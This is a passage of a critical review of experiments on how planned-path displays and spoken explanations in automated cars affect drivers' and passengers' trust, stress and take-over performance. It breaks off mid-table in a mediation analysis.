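Even if the 87% is right, it comes from unusually favourable conditions. Participants knew that some paths would be unsafe, their only job was to find them, and the task was short, with only six photos. Swain and colleagues cite an experiment by Greenlee and colleagues in which 22 people watched for dangerously stopped cars during simulated automated driving, and their detection rate fell by more than 30% over 40 minutes.

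Unsafe plans were also far more common than they would be in any car on sale. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, measured how often people miss hazards when hazards are rare. Participants watched dashboard-camera clips lasting a third of a second and reported whether each contained a hazard that required an immediate response. They missed 18.2% of hazards when half of the clips had one, and 39.7% when only 4% did. Their overall accuracy still rose to about 97% at the lower rate, because they raised fewer false alarms. In a further experiment, with hazards in only 1% of clips, people missed 56.9%. Warning participants about the effect beforehand made no significant difference.

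Participants' ability to tell hazards from ordinary traffic, measured by d′, hardly changed, but they became more reluctant to report a hazard. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, reanalysed the data and found the same problem even among the quarter of hazards that other drivers had rated the most dangerous. When participants got feedback, they missed these at least twice as often at 4% prevalence as at 50%. People may also respond more slowly when hazards are rarer. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026) reported average response times of 0.28 seconds when every clip had a hazard and 1.67 seconds when half did, although the two experiments differed in other ways.

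It isn't certain that people would respond to unsafe paths as they do to unsafe traffic. In Kosovicheva and colleagues' experiments, the effect largely depended on telling people after each clip whether they had been right. Without this feedback, misses rose only from 23.6% to 26.6%, not a significant increase. Swain and colleagues gave feedback only during practice. But drivers get some feedback on the road, because they notice when they have braked for nothing. Kosovicheva and colleagues suspect that this makes them less likely to respond to real hazards. A displayed path that clearly leads into a lorry might also be harder to overlook than a hazard in a brief clip. Testing whether the effect extends to displayed paths would require showing each person hundreds of them, nearly all safe.

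The clips also suggest that a figure of 87% means little without a comparison. When half of the clips had a hazard, people with no display and only a third of a second to look missed 18.2% of the hazards and raised false alarms on 8.6% of the other clips, an accuracy of about 87%. People can therefore reach such a score on road scenes without a displayed path. This doesn't show that the path is useless, because recognising a hazard and judging a plan are different tasks.

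Swain and colleagues' participants, by contrast, had no time limit. They took an average of 4.75 seconds to decide about an unsafe path, during which a car at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 66 metres. According to Kosovicheva and colleagues, drivers have 1.5 to 2 seconds to perceive, understand and respond to a hazard. Comparing the two figures somewhat exaggerates the participants' slowness, because the 4.75 seconds include moving a cursor to the right button, and a driver would already know the scene before the path turned dangerous. Swain and colleagues say they wanted to test whether people could interpret the path, not to simulate a realistic take-over, for which they recommend simulator and road studies.

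### A Level 3 car that needs supervision

Swain and colleagues call their car conditionally automated, or Level 3, and say such cars require active supervision. That doesn't fit the SAE levels. PAVE (2026), a public education campaign on automated vehicles, lists constant supervision in its chart under the driver support features of Levels 0 to 2, and Ebinger and colleagues likewise describe Level 3 drivers as free to do other things.

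The instructions told participants to pay attention, as at Level 2, and to be ready to take over on request, as at Level 3, but the failures they had to catch came without any request. In a real Level 3 car, the driver might be answering emails when the path turned towards a pedestrian, and would have no duty to notice. The experiment is therefore more relevant to Level 2 cars, whose drivers should already be watching the road.

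The display can help only if the driver is attentive. Swain and colleagues illustrate silent failures with a fatal crash in which Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, failed to detect an articulated lorry turning across its path and gave no warning. A coloured path running straight into the lorry might have alerted an attentive driver several seconds earlier, but the driver in that crash was not paying attention to the road.

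## Online video experiments with and without the displayed path

Unlike the photo experiment, the 2022 video experiment by Colley and colleagues had a comparison group that didn't see the path. Participants watched footage of a real city drive, and those who saw the path trusted the car less. Average trust was 3.11 on a five-point scale with the path and 3.54 without it.

A year later, a second experiment led by the same researcher found the opposite.

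### One city drive, eight displays

The researchers filmed a drive through the busy centre of Ulm, Germany, with a phone on the passenger's side. People walk beside the road, some cross in front of the car, and at the end a parked vehicle pulls out into traffic. The 216 participants, all in the United States, each watched one of eight versions of the video. The versions covered every combination of showing or hiding the coloured objects (detection), the circles and arrows for other road users (prediction), and the arrows for the car's own path (planning). About 27 people saw each version, so about 108 saw the car's path and 108 did not.

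The trust score came from two items of Körber's questionnaire, "I trust the system" and "I can rely on the system". Colley and colleagues scored the items about predictability separately.

Displaying the path had no significant effect on the predictability score, or on how far people agreed that it was always clear what the car would do next, even though the display was meant to show exactly that. Perhaps people could already guess the next move from the video, or didn't understand the arrows. The introduction that Colley and colleagues quote told participants what the car could do, but not what the arrows or their colours meant.

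Trust dropped by 0.43 points, or about 0.43 standard deviations. A rough calculation from the published averages gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.17 to 0.69 points.

When the researchers compared the eight versions in pairs, they found no significant differences in trust. This is weak evidence against an effect, because each version had only about 27 people and the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons (there are 28 possible pairs). Even if the path lowered trust by 0.43 standard deviations, a given pair would show a significant difference less than one time in ten.

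A better reason for caution is that the study was exploratory and ran many tests. Colley and colleagues analysed about 30 ratings and tested each for seven effects (the three displays and their combinations). If the displays had no effect, about ten of the roughly 210 tests would still come out significant at the usual 5% level. The trust result had a p-value of 0.001, so it is less likely than most of the others to be a false positive, but it still needed to be replicated.

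### Why people rated the car's abilities lower

People who saw the path also gave the car lower ratings for recognising signposts and for predicting what pedestrians and other vehicles would do. The drive was the same in every version, and the path contained no information about signposts.

Colley and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which people judge one quality of a thing by their impression of another. The detection and prediction displays came from real neural networks, so they flickered and were sometimes wrong. People who saw the mistakes may have given the car lower ratings for unrelated skills. For example, ratings of its steering fell from 5.99 to 5.64 out of 7 when the predictions were visible, although the steering was identical.

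This explains the effect of the predictions better than the effect of the path. The path was drawn by hand, so it contained no software errors for people to notice. But it changed from blue to pink as certainty fell, and some viewers may have concluded that the car was unsure of its route.

Clutter is a less likely explanation for the drop in trust. The prediction display made the view seem more cluttered (4.16 out of 7, against 2.53 without it) and increased mental workload, but it didn't significantly change trust. Showing the path lowered trust without significantly affecting perceived clutter or workload.

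Another result fits the idea that a path is hard to interpret on its own. People found the reasons for the car's behaviour less clear when they saw the path without coloured objects than when they saw neither. When the objects were coloured, adding the path made the reasons clearer. An arrow pointing towards a pedestrian is presumably less worrying if she is coloured bright red, which shows that the car has detected her. But the differences in clarity were less than a point, and Colley and colleagues report no such pattern for trust.

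### Whether the drop corrected overtrust

Colley and colleagues interpret their results as a sign of overtrust. People who saw no display rated the car at least as highly on almost everything as people who did. Either their trust was already well calibrated, or they were relying on a car they didn't understand. The researchers think the second explanation is more likely because participants reported only a medium interest in automated vehicles. On this view, a display that lowers trust corrects overtrust.

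People can trust a car for poor reasons and still trust it about the right amount. The experiment didn't measure how much trust this car warranted. The average of 3.54 was only about half a point above neutral, and the researchers describe no driving error in the video. The path may therefore have corrected overtrust or created undertrust. Since everyone watched the same drive, the experiment also can't show whether the path changed trust sensitivity.

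The researchers' practical advice is also hard to reconcile with their data. They write that they found no significant negative effects of displaying additional information, and recommend combining all three displays. But in their own analysis, the path significantly lowered trust and the predictions significantly increased workload. Lower trust may be a good thing, as they argue elsewhere in the paper, but a car maker would still want to know about it.

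### The opposite result in 2023

*Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles on Trust* (Colley, Speidel and colleagues, 2023) describes two more online experiments. In the first, 280 people watched a computer-generated city ride of about two minutes. Twelve versions showed the planned path and other vehicles' predicted paths as a line, a double line or a cone, with or without colour and fading to indicate uncertainty. A thirteenth version showed no paths. Trust didn't differ significantly between the versions, but only 21 people saw the one without paths, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

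For the second experiment, the researchers drove a test vehicle with cameras, radar and laser scanners, and fed the recorded data to a working planner. They drew the planner's path on the video as a line that went from blue (certain) to red (uncertain). The 238 participants saw the car's own path, the predicted paths of other vehicles, both or neither. Showing the car's own path raised trust this time.

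| | 2022 experiment | 2023 experiment with real footage |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 216 | 238 |
| Scene | Busy city centre | Calm town |
| Source of the path | Drawn by hand | Working planner |
| Trust without the path (1–5) | 3.54 | 3.41 |
| Trust with the path (1–5) | 3.11 | 3.71 |
| Clarity of the car's next action (1–7) | No significant effect | 4.90 without, 5.10 with |

The evidence for this increase is somewhat weaker than it looks. A test comparing all four groups found no significant difference in trust (p = 0.09). The separate test of the path was significant (p = 0.004), but it has 152 degrees of freedom, and 238 people in four groups should give 234. This could be a misprint, or the test could have left out some people's data. A rough calculation from the averages gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.06 to 0.54 points for the increase.

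Still, chance alone probably can't explain why the experiments disagree, because their effects differ by 0.73 points, about four times the standard error of that difference. Differences in the drives, the displays or the participants probably contributed. Colley and colleagues don't discuss the earlier drop in trust when they interpret the new result.

The experiments differ in too many ways to identify the cause. The 2023 participants were about ten years older on average, and about half were women, compared with three-quarters in 2022. The 2023 display was a continuous line instead of a row of arrows. Uncertainty colours alone can't explain the different results, because both experiments used them.

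Two other differences seem more promising as explanations. In 2023, participants read what the line and its colours meant before the video began. The scene may also matter, because a path around a roundabout shows passengers where the car is going, which they might well be wondering. In a street full of pedestrians, they may care more about whether the car will stop, which a path doesn't necessarily show. A researcher could test both ideas by showing the same display, with and without an explanation, on a calm drive and on a crowded street.

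Comments from the 2023 participants show that the same display can raise or lower trust. One person who saw no path reported worrying the whole time about where the vehicle was going. Another, who saw the path, said the uncertainty colours made them doubt that the car could drive.

The path shown in the 2023 experiment was more realistic because it came from a real planner, but a human drove the car and the software calculated its plans afterwards. The displayed path could therefore differ from the car's movements, although the researchers believe the differences were minor and no participant mentioned any. They also acknowledge that a test of calibration would have to quantify the automation's capability and compare several levels of it.

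### Less stress, but no reported gain in trust

*Shared intention and shared awareness for conditional automated driving*, published online in December 2024, compared the coloured band from the photo experiment with no display. The 394 participants monitored an automated car in six videos, each 10 to 15 seconds long. The researchers randomly assigned conditions with no display, the band alone, or the band with the blue boxes. After each video, participants rated their trust, situation awareness, stress and acceptance of the technology.

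The band reduced stress and increased both perceived usefulness and people's intention to use automated vehicles. The abstract lists trust among the measures but mentions no effect on it. If the band had clearly raised trust, the researchers would probably have said so there, but the omission doesn't establish that there was no effect, let alone that trust was the same after safe and unsafe driving.

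Displaying the planned path could plausibly reduce stress without changing trust, because a person who can see where the car will go in the next few seconds has fewer surprises to brace for. For a robotaxi passenger, lower stress is a benefit in itself. For a driver who must catch failures the car doesn't warn her about, it could be a benefit or a danger, depending on whether she is calmer because she can check the plan easily or because she has stopped checking it.

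The boxes also increased perceived usefulness and intentions to use automated vehicles, although they had made no significant difference in the photo experiment. This fits Swain and colleagues' suggestion that boxes might help more when the scene is moving. But the boxes always appeared with the band, so if their comparison group included people who saw no display, the band may have caused some of the difference.

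### Three days of virtual commuting

Most of these participants saw a display for no more than a few minutes, while a car's owner would see it every day. Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, asked 50 people in the United States to watch an eight-minute commute every morning and evening for three days. Trust rose from 3.43 on the first day to 3.78 on the second and 3.92 on the third, on a five-point scale.

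This increase of 0.49 points is larger than the effect of the path in either of Colley's experiments with real footage. The videos showed a perception display and predictions about pedestrians, both based on the 2022 experiment, but no planned path, so the path can't have caused the increase. Jansen and colleagues left it out because planning software often needs satellite positioning or laser-scanner data, which they didn't have for their videos. Some participants asked for the path in their comments.

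The experiment can't show whether the perception display was responsible either, because everybody saw it. Jansen and colleagues suggest that transparent displays can foster trust, but people might have come to trust the car just as quickly by watching six uneventful commutes with no graphics.

Some of the other ratings point towards familiarity. Ratings of usefulness, satisfaction and situation awareness did not change significantly from day to day, though one might expect them to improve by the third day if people were gradually learning to use the display. The car seemed more predictable by the third day (4.05 out of 5, up from 3.83), even though nothing on the screen showed its plans. Participants had by then travelled the same 2.5-kilometre route six times, in alternating directions, so they had other ways of learning what to expect.

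Trust has also grown in experiments that varied something other than a display. In *Driving Style* (2019), 43 people used real automated vehicles that either slowed to "peek" at junctions, as a human driver might, or drove straight through as if the way was already known to be clear. Trust rose over repeated trials for both driving styles, with no significant difference between them. But familiarity doesn't always raise trust. Jansen and colleagues cite a simulator study by Large and colleagues in which trust stayed stable over five consecutive days.

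A third possibility is that the later videos happened to be more reassuring. Everyone watched the six commutes in the same order, so the third day always had the same traffic. Randomising the order would keep differences between the videos from looking like a change over time, and adding a second group that watched without the graphics would separate the effect of the display from that of familiarity. If trust rose equally in both groups, the display would not be the cause.

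Even if the display did raise trust, that could be a problem. The graphics contained errors because the software sometimes mislabelled objects or misjudged what pedestrians would do. Average trust might have risen because people learned that these errors were harmless, which would be reasonable if the car kept driving well. It might also have risen because they stopped noticing the errors, which would be dangerous in a car that needed supervision.

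### Wrong explanations of good driving

A display can also be wrong when the driving is fine. To test this, Kaufman and colleagues kept the driving the same in *What Did My Car Say?* (2025) and changed the information the car gave passengers.

The 232 participants watched computer-generated clips in which the car dealt with hazards such as jaywalking pedestrians, flat tyres and erratic drivers. As the car acted, a voice and text on the dashboard explained what it was doing and why. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, the correct explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." A second version gave the right action but wrongly gave a cyclist as the reason. A third got both the action and the reason wrong, stating that the car was merging right while it was slowing down.

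Each person saw nine situations, once with each of the three explanations, making 27 clips in random order. The researchers had created 27 situations in total but later dropped three because they noticed flaws in the driving, such as speeding. In the other 24, the car drove well and lawfully.

| | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
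| Confidence in its driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rather rely on the car than take control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

So trust falls when the explanation is wrong and the driving is unchanged, at least if comfort with relying on the car is a fair measure of trust. The size of the drop in confidence is more surprising, because people rated the car's driving more than two points lower when both parts of the explanation were wrong, even though they could see it handle the situation equally well each time. Jansen and colleagues cite a related finding by Woide and colleagues that displaying nonexistent vehicles undermined trust.

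This resembles the halo effect that Colley and colleagues proposed in 2022, which can also raise people's ratings of the car. In the 2023 experiment with real footage, people who saw both the car's own path and the predicted paths of other vehicles rated the car's braking and acceleration 5.83 out of 7, while people who saw neither rated the same driving 4.88.

Within the third version, the researchers also compared mistakenly announced actions that would have caused a crash with harmless ones, such as a wrong turn. Confidence in the car's driving was 0.45 points lower after the dangerous announcements. Comfort was 0.38 points lower, but this difference was not quite significant. As in the photo experiment, people therefore seem to respond to what an announced plan would do, even when the car does something else.

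Whether passengers *should* trust the car less depends on where the explanation comes from. If the software that steers the car also misclassified the pedestrian as a cyclist, the error is a reason to trust its future driving less. If a separate program generates the explanations, the steering software may have interpreted the scene correctly, and a passenger who takes over could drive worse than it would have. Passengers usually can't tell which is the case. The researchers suggest separate indicators for the driving system and the explanation system, but note that these could mislead people if the two systems are connected.

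The experiment probably exaggerates how much attention people would pay to explanations in a real car. Participants saw each drive three times with only the explanation changing, and two-thirds of the explanations were wrong. Afterwards, they rated the accuracy of the explanations as more important to their decisions than the car's driving ability, though the researchers admit this may be partly a result of the design. Every version included an explanation, so the results can't show whether correct explanations raised trust.

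Participants' answers to questions about their trust in automated vehicles in general hardly changed between before and after the clips, except that they felt they understood less about why the vehicles make decisions. These questions alone would not have shown the large drops in comfort and confidence after individual clips.

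## Laboratory rides in which the automation drives correctly

People who sat in a laboratory vehicle mostly trusted it more when they could see or hear what it was about to do, whereas a displayed path lowered trust in the 2022 online video experiment. But the automation in the laboratory rides never made a dangerous mistake, so these experiments can't show whether people would have kept their extra trust when it wasn't warranted.

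### Paths, symbols and sounds

Three experiments compared displays. In *The influence of system transparency on trust*, Oliveira, Burns and colleagues (2020) sent employees of a British car maker around an indoor arena in a small driverless pod. In *Investigating what level of visual information inspires trust in a user*, Ma, Morris and colleagues (2021) projected filmed drives in front of a parked van and put a tablet where its instrument panel would be. In *How manoeuvre information via auditory (spatial and beep) and visual UI*, Kim, van Egmond and Happee (2024) had participants do a typing task in a simulator at Delft University of Technology while the car drove itself.

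| | Oliveira and colleagues | Ma and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 25, who each tried every display | 30, in three groups of 10 | 27, who each tried every display |
| Displays | Hazards and planned path, as an animation, over a camera image or on the windscreen | Traffic signs and detected objects, with or without the planned action | Text and picture of the manoeuvre, alone, with a beep or with moving sounds |
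| Comparison | Journey information only | No display | Symbol for the automation mode only |
| Trust measure | 12 questions, total 12–84 | 20 questions, total 20–140 | 4 questions, each 1–7 |

All three teams took trust questions from a questionnaire that Jian and colleagues published in 2000.

In the pod, average trust was 60.4 before the first ride, 64.0 after a ride with the animation, 64.9 after one with the camera image and 66.0 after one with the windscreen display. These increases were all statistically significant, but some of the gain may have come from riding in the pod and arriving safely. The ride with only journey information is a better comparison, and only the windscreen display led to significantly higher trust than that ride (p = 0.017). The effect was about half a standard deviation of the differences between each person's two scores. It would not remain significant after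 a standard correction for the ten comparisons that Oliveira and colleagues made between conditions.

Participants didn't rate the pod's technical competence significantly higher with any of the three displays than with the plain screen. They complained a lot about the windscreen display, mostly because the image was dark and the path slid almost out of view in turns. The crude graphics didn't prevent a gain in trust, which is some evidence that people judge more than how good a display looks.

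The pod's displays always showed hazards and the planned path together, so either could have caused the gain. Ma and colleagues at least partly separated the two. Trust averaged 91.3 points per person without a display and 91.7 with a display of traffic signs and detected objects. Adding what the car would do next raised it to 104.7, an increase of about two-thirds of a point per question. On the face of it, trust depends on seeing the plan rather than what the car has detected.

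The evidence for this is much weaker than the reported p-value (below 0.001) suggests. For each of ten videos, Ma and colleagues added up the scores of the ten people in each group. Comparing these video totals for the first two groups gives the published test statistic, 40.5, so the test evidently treated the videos as the sample instead of the people. The group that saw the plan had a higher total for every video, but a group that happened to include a few unusually trusting people would have too.

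The gap had already appeared after the first two-minute video, with averages of 101.3 with the plan and 85.5 without a display. Either the display worked very quickly or the groups differed from the start. Ma and colleagues don't report how much individual scores varied. If the standard deviation was 20 points, or one point per question, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the final 13 points between two groups of ten about one time in seven.

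The trust score also included questions that Ma and colleagues had added about the feedback, so part of the increase may reflect satisfaction with the display. Trust also rose from 85.5 to 95.2 in the group that had no display. As in the three-day commuting study, people may have grown more trusting just by watching uneventful drives, although everyone saw the videos in the same order.

Kim and colleagues provide better evidence that sound helps when people are busy. Their simulated car overtook, slowed for a traffic jam, left the motorway and drove through a roundabout. One type of sound was a beep that was the same for every manoeuvre, while the other was a moving sound that mimicked each one. When the car overtook, for example, a tone moved from the front right speaker to the rear as the slower car fell behind.

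People gave significantly more trusting answers to all four questions when either kind of sound was added to the picture than with the mode symbol alone. The type of display accounted for 20% to 39% of the variation in their answers, after allowing for differences between people. The effect was largest for suspicion about the car's intentions. Trust didn't differ significantly between the beep and the moving sounds, but 15 of the 27 participants called the moving sounds annoying, and one said this of the beep.

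Eye tracking suggests that the silent visual display had less effect because participants were typing and missed most of what it showed. They looked at the display about 4% of the time and at the road about 5%, whichever display they had.

The sounds also improved situation awareness, which the researchers measured by asking people after each manoeuvre what was happening and what the car would do. But the sounds themselves supplied much of the answer, and participants hardly looked at the road. A driver who hears that the car is overtaking can answer correctly without having checked the next lane for a motorcycle.

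### Announcing a manoeuvre before or after it happens

In *Look Who's Talking Now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) tested whether the timing of an explanation matters. Each of 32 people took four simulated drives of six to eight minutes, with three unexpected events per drive. On one drive, a voice explained the car's action seven seconds in advance ("Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down."). On another, the voice gave the explanation within a second after the car acted. On a third, the car explained the situation in advance and then asked for permission to act, and on the fourth it said nothing.

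Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 on questions about the car's competence, predictability, dependability and similar qualities. Trust was higher with advance explanations than in each of the other three conditions. A calculation from the published test suggests that the conditions accounted for about 13% of the variation in trust, after allowing for differences between people. When the researchers averaged the drives with explanations before the action and those with explanations after it, trust was not significantly higher than without explanations.

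In an interview with Newman in *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers?*, Lionel Robert, one of the researchers, compares the car to a person running late. Someone who phones ahead keeps more of your trust than someone who apologises afterwards. The comparison also suggests a limit, since phoning ahead only helps if the person then arrives when they said they would. In this experiment, the car always did what it had announced.

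The events may explain some of the difference, because each condition had its own set, according to the published list. The drive with advance explanations included an oversized vehicle and a traffic jam, while the one with later explanations included a lorry that stopped abruptly. Watching a car swerve around a stopped lorry could lower trust regardless of when the explanation comes. Varying the pairing of events and explanations across participants would have removed this problem.

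A car can give seven seconds' warning of a detour or a lane change, but not of an emergency stop for a child who runs into the road. The benefit that Du and colleagues found may therefore not extend to the manoeuvres that frighten people most.

Participants rated their trust lower when the car asked for permission than when it explained its plan and then acted by itself. They also considered the car less intelligent when it asked. But when they ranked the four drives by trust, the two conditions didn't differ significantly. Perhaps people like having a veto even though it makes the car seem less capable. These findings matter for Level 2 cars that propose a manoeuvre and wait for the driver to confirm it.

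None of the explanations significantly changed anxiety. However, *Design requirements for car-to-driver interaction in the context of semi-autonomous driving*, a dissertation covering four experiments in simulators and real cars, reports that advance alerts reduced it. Discussing a similar conflict with earlier work, Du and colleagues suggest that people who do part of the driving are more aware when the car does something they didn't intend. Their own participants had no driving to do. The researchers had also told them beforehand that the car could drive safely on its own, which may have left little anxiety to reduce.

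### Saying what the car is doing, or why

An announcement can state the action, the reason or both. In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) compared all three with no message in a simulator at Stanford University. The 64 students drove themselves, but the car braked automatically when an obstacle such as a jaywalker or debris appeared. About a second before it braked, they heard "Car is braking", "Obstacle ahead", "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" or nothing, depending on their group.

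Drivers who heard the reason, with or without the action, accepted the system more. They gave it an average score of 24.3, apparently out of 40, compared with 21.4 from the other drivers, a difference of about 0.57 standard deviations. Koo and colleagues interpret this score as trust, but it combines ratings of how intelligent, helpful, reliable and dominant the car seemed, and a dominant car isn't necessarily trustworthy.

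Drivers felt best when they heard only the reason for the car's action and worst when they heard both the reason and the action. But those who heard both drove most safely, running over the edge of the road 1.06 times on average, compared with 2.81 times for those who heard only that the car was braking. When the car did not announce that it was braking, hearing the reason made no difference to this measure.

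Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" implies that the car is in charge, which makes drivers passive even about steering, which is still their job. The combined message was harder to process, but it kept them involved. If this is right, planned-path displays in Level 2 cars may also make drivers passive, because a path shows what the car will do but not why.

This explanation needs more evidence, though. Running over the road edge was the only one of six driving measures that differed significantly; the others included collisions, speeding and missed stop signs. The design allowed three tests for each measure (one for each part of the message and one for the combination), so about one of the 18 tests would be significant by chance even if the messages had no effect on driving. The result also concerns how well people steered, not how well they supervised the automation, because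 the car always braked for a good reason and nobody had to overrule it.

Ma and colleagues recognise that their result seems to contradict this one. They treat showing what the car has detected as similar to giving a reason, and in their experiment this information raised trust only when they also showed the planned action.

The results may conflict because the participants were in different situations. In the Stanford simulator, drivers heard a braking sound and felt the pedal move about a second after the message, so telling them that the car was braking added little. They were also steering, so they needed to know about the obstacle. People watching a film from a parked van weren't steering and had no physical cues that the car was about to change lanes. A passenger may mostly want to know what will happen next, while a driver also needs to know what to look out for. An experiment could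 test this by giving drivers and passengers the same messages on the same drive.

### Information and situation in newer experiments

Even when the automation does nothing wrong, the traffic around it can change trust more than the display does. Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano showed this in *Information vs situation* (2025), an online study that used still pictures and short narrations instead of a ride. They asked 206 drivers in late 2023 and early 2024 to imagine two journeys. On a motorway, another car cut in dangerously and the automated car braked hard. In a suburb, the automated car slowed to 20 kilometres per hour for no visible reason before a school came into view from behind some trees.

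Half of the participants saw only navigation and speed. The others saw everything the car was processing, along with its recommended action. After each scene, participants ticked statements such as "I feel that the car is reliable", which gave a trust score from −2 to 4.

More information raised trust when the other car cut in, but only slightly. A randomly chosen person given more information would have a higher trust score than one given less about 60% of the time, counting ties as half. The type of journey mattered more. By the final scene, a randomly chosen person on the suburban journey would have a higher score than one on the motorway about 70% of the time.

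Trust fell on the motorway even though the car had dealt correctly with another driver's mistake. People apparently trusted the car less because of a danger it had avoided, which suggests that trust does not always track competence.

Tanevska and colleagues also asked participants what they would do, from checking their phone to taking over. The amount of information made almost no difference, except that when the car slowed down in the suburb, people who saw more information left more of the driving to it. This was probably the better decision, because the car had a good reason to slow down. The result is the closest these experiments come to showing that a display improved reliance. But participants only chose from a list of actions, and the study had no matching scene in which the car slowed down by mistake.

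Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Box to Transparency*, used a simulator and recorded when people braked as well as what they reported. Each of the 29 participants rode with no visualisation, with a standard one, and with an enhanced one that showed the car's intentions and reasoning. The enhanced version raised perceived usefulness by 28.5% and improved trust in the car's functions.

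Participants' pupils were also 15.3% smaller, which Li and colleagues interpret as lower mental effort. However, pupils shrink in brighter light, and the graphics may have brightened the view. The researchers conclude that good visualisations allow "balanced trust calibration", but the unusual events they describe, such as a pedestrian stepping onto a crossing, were hazards for the car to handle rather than errors it made.

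### Less undertrust or more overtrust

These experiments can't measure trust sensitivity, because the vehicle never behaved unsafely. Suppose a display raises trust after safe rides from 60 to 66. The same display might lower trust after a dangerous manoeuvre from 55 to 30, or raise it from 55 to 61, and the data from safe rides would be the same either way.

Recording what people do doesn't solve this problem, because when the car is always right, even someone who never intervenes has perfect decision accuracy. Ma and colleagues deliberately left out near misses and accidents because these might substantially change people's views of automated vehicles. That makes sense for comparing displays under steady conditions, but a test of calibration has to measure those changes.

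To know whether 66 is too high or too low, we'd also need to know what the vehicle can do. The pod's displays were staged. Oliveira and colleagues had programmed its route, placed cardboard pedestrians along it and prepared animations that appeared at the right places. Participants had the impression that the pod was recognising hazards, but the display would not have marked a stranger who wandered into the arena. Although the ride was safe, some of the additional trust may have rested on an ability that the display only appeared to demonstrate.

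It is also unclear whether these participants trusted the vehicles too little to begin with. Their average trust score before the first pod ride was 60.4, well above the scale's midpoint of 48, perhaps because they all worked for a car maker.

Designers who aim for higher trust could make overtrust worse without noticing. In *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*, Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to adjust 16 features of a simulated windscreen display, including whether to draw the planned path and how boldly. The algorithm searched for designs that people rated high for trust, safety, acceptance and appearance, and low for mental effort. In this three-day online study of 74 people, continuing the adjustments after the first day improved all of these ratings.

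The algorithm received people's ratings but no information about how much trust the car deserved. If a bold path reassures people even when the car drives badly, this method would tend to select one. Colley and colleagues warn that overtrust could lead people to fall asleep when they should be monitoring the car. Including rides with errors, as some simulator experiments do, would at least reveal designs that raise trust at the wrong moments.

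### Reassurance for passengers

Reassurance may be a good aim for passengers who have no duty to supervise. The pod Oliveira and colleagues studied had no steering wheel or pedals, and they argue that showing passengers how the system works has no bearing on task performance because passengers have no task. If a vehicle is safe and its passenger is nervous, a display that calms her improves the ride and puts nobody at risk. This argument doesn't apply to the Delft participants, who were in a Level 3 car and might have had to resume driving, let alone to the Stanford students, who were steering.

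Passengers still make decisions that depend on trust, such as whether to get in, whether to send a child alone and whether to press the emergency stop, which the pod had. A display that reassures people whatever the vehicle does would mislead them in all of these decisions. Reassurance is a reasonable goal only when someone other than the passenger has established that the vehicle is safe.

Passengers may not want the reassurance for long. In interviews after the pod rides, some participants said that trust comes with time and that they would eventually stop needing the display. Others wanted to read, work or look out of the window, or saw no point in watching hazards they could do nothing about. The animation and the camera image also made some participants feel motion sick. A robotaxi could show its planned path on a passenger's first few rides and then let her switch the display off.

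## Simulator experiments in which the automation fails

Wang and colleagues put drivers in a simulated car that repeatedly failed to detect hazards. Drivers who could see its planned path trusted the car more than drivers who couldn't, even though the path ran straight through the pedestrians and other hazards that the car missed. It is doubtful whether seeing the path prevented any collisions.

### Six hazards that the car missed

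In this 2026 experiment, 48 drivers each supervised a Level 2 car on a loop through a simulated town. They sat in a cabin on a moving platform, and any graphics appeared over the road, as on a head-up display. Twelve drivers had no display, 12 saw boxes around the objects the car had detected, 12 saw the planned path, and 12 saw both. The path was a green line covering the next three to five seconds, with shading for the car's safety margin. Half of each group drove by day and half at night.

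Every driver experienced six silent failures. In three of them the hazard was in plain view, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light. In the other three the hazard was hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle. Drivers who saw boxes could notice that the hazard didn't have one, and drivers who saw the path could notice that it led into the hazard. They had about ten seconds between the first visible clue and the collision. Braking or steering counted as taking over. After each event, drivers rated their trust, their situation awareness and how safe they felt.

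| Difference from no display | Boxes | Planned path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Not significant | +15.5 | +20.8 |
| Situation awareness | +0.61 | Not significant | Not significant |

Trust scores averaged 45.7, and the highest was 91. The path's effect was about 0.6 standard deviations, and the combined effect was about 0.8. Awareness scores averaged 5.2, with a maximum of 7. Drivers who saw only the boxes reported more awareness than those who saw both displays, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the combination showed too much at once.

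Ma and colleagues' experiment in the parked van had pointed the same way on trust.

The trust result is probably less certain than it looks, however. Each driver gave up to six ratings, and ratings from the same person tend to be similar, so the effective sample is closer to 48 drivers than to 288 ratings. But the published p-values fit a test with about 240 degrees of freedom, which would treat the ratings as independent, rather than the 40 or so printed beside them. If two ratings from the same driver correlated at 0.5, which seems plausible, the standard error for the difference between two groups would be roughly 8 points, while the published test implies about 5.

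 The 15.5-point rise would then no longer be statistically significant, and the 20.8-point rise would be borderline.

### Whether the displays prevented collisions

Drivers took over in time in 186 of the 218 failures that Wang and colleagues count, or about 85%. They did much worse at night and when something hid the hazard. Display type had no significant main effect.

The displays may still have made a difference, because the statistical model adjusted for situation awareness. If boxes help drivers by making them more aware, comparing equally aware drivers hides that benefit. Wang and colleagues don't report the share of collisions avoided with each display, which would be a simpler comparison. By their own calculation, they also had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the display.

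They then used a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into a part that passes through an intermediate variable and a part that doesn't. It has three steps:

- Estimate how much each display changes situation awareness.
- Estimate how much the chance of a successful take-over rises with awareness, among drivers with the same display. Here the estimate was 0.512 for each point of awareness.
- Multiply the two. The product is the indirect effect, and whatever difference between the displays remains is the direct effect.

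| Compared with no display | Change in awareness | Indirect effect | Direct effect | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
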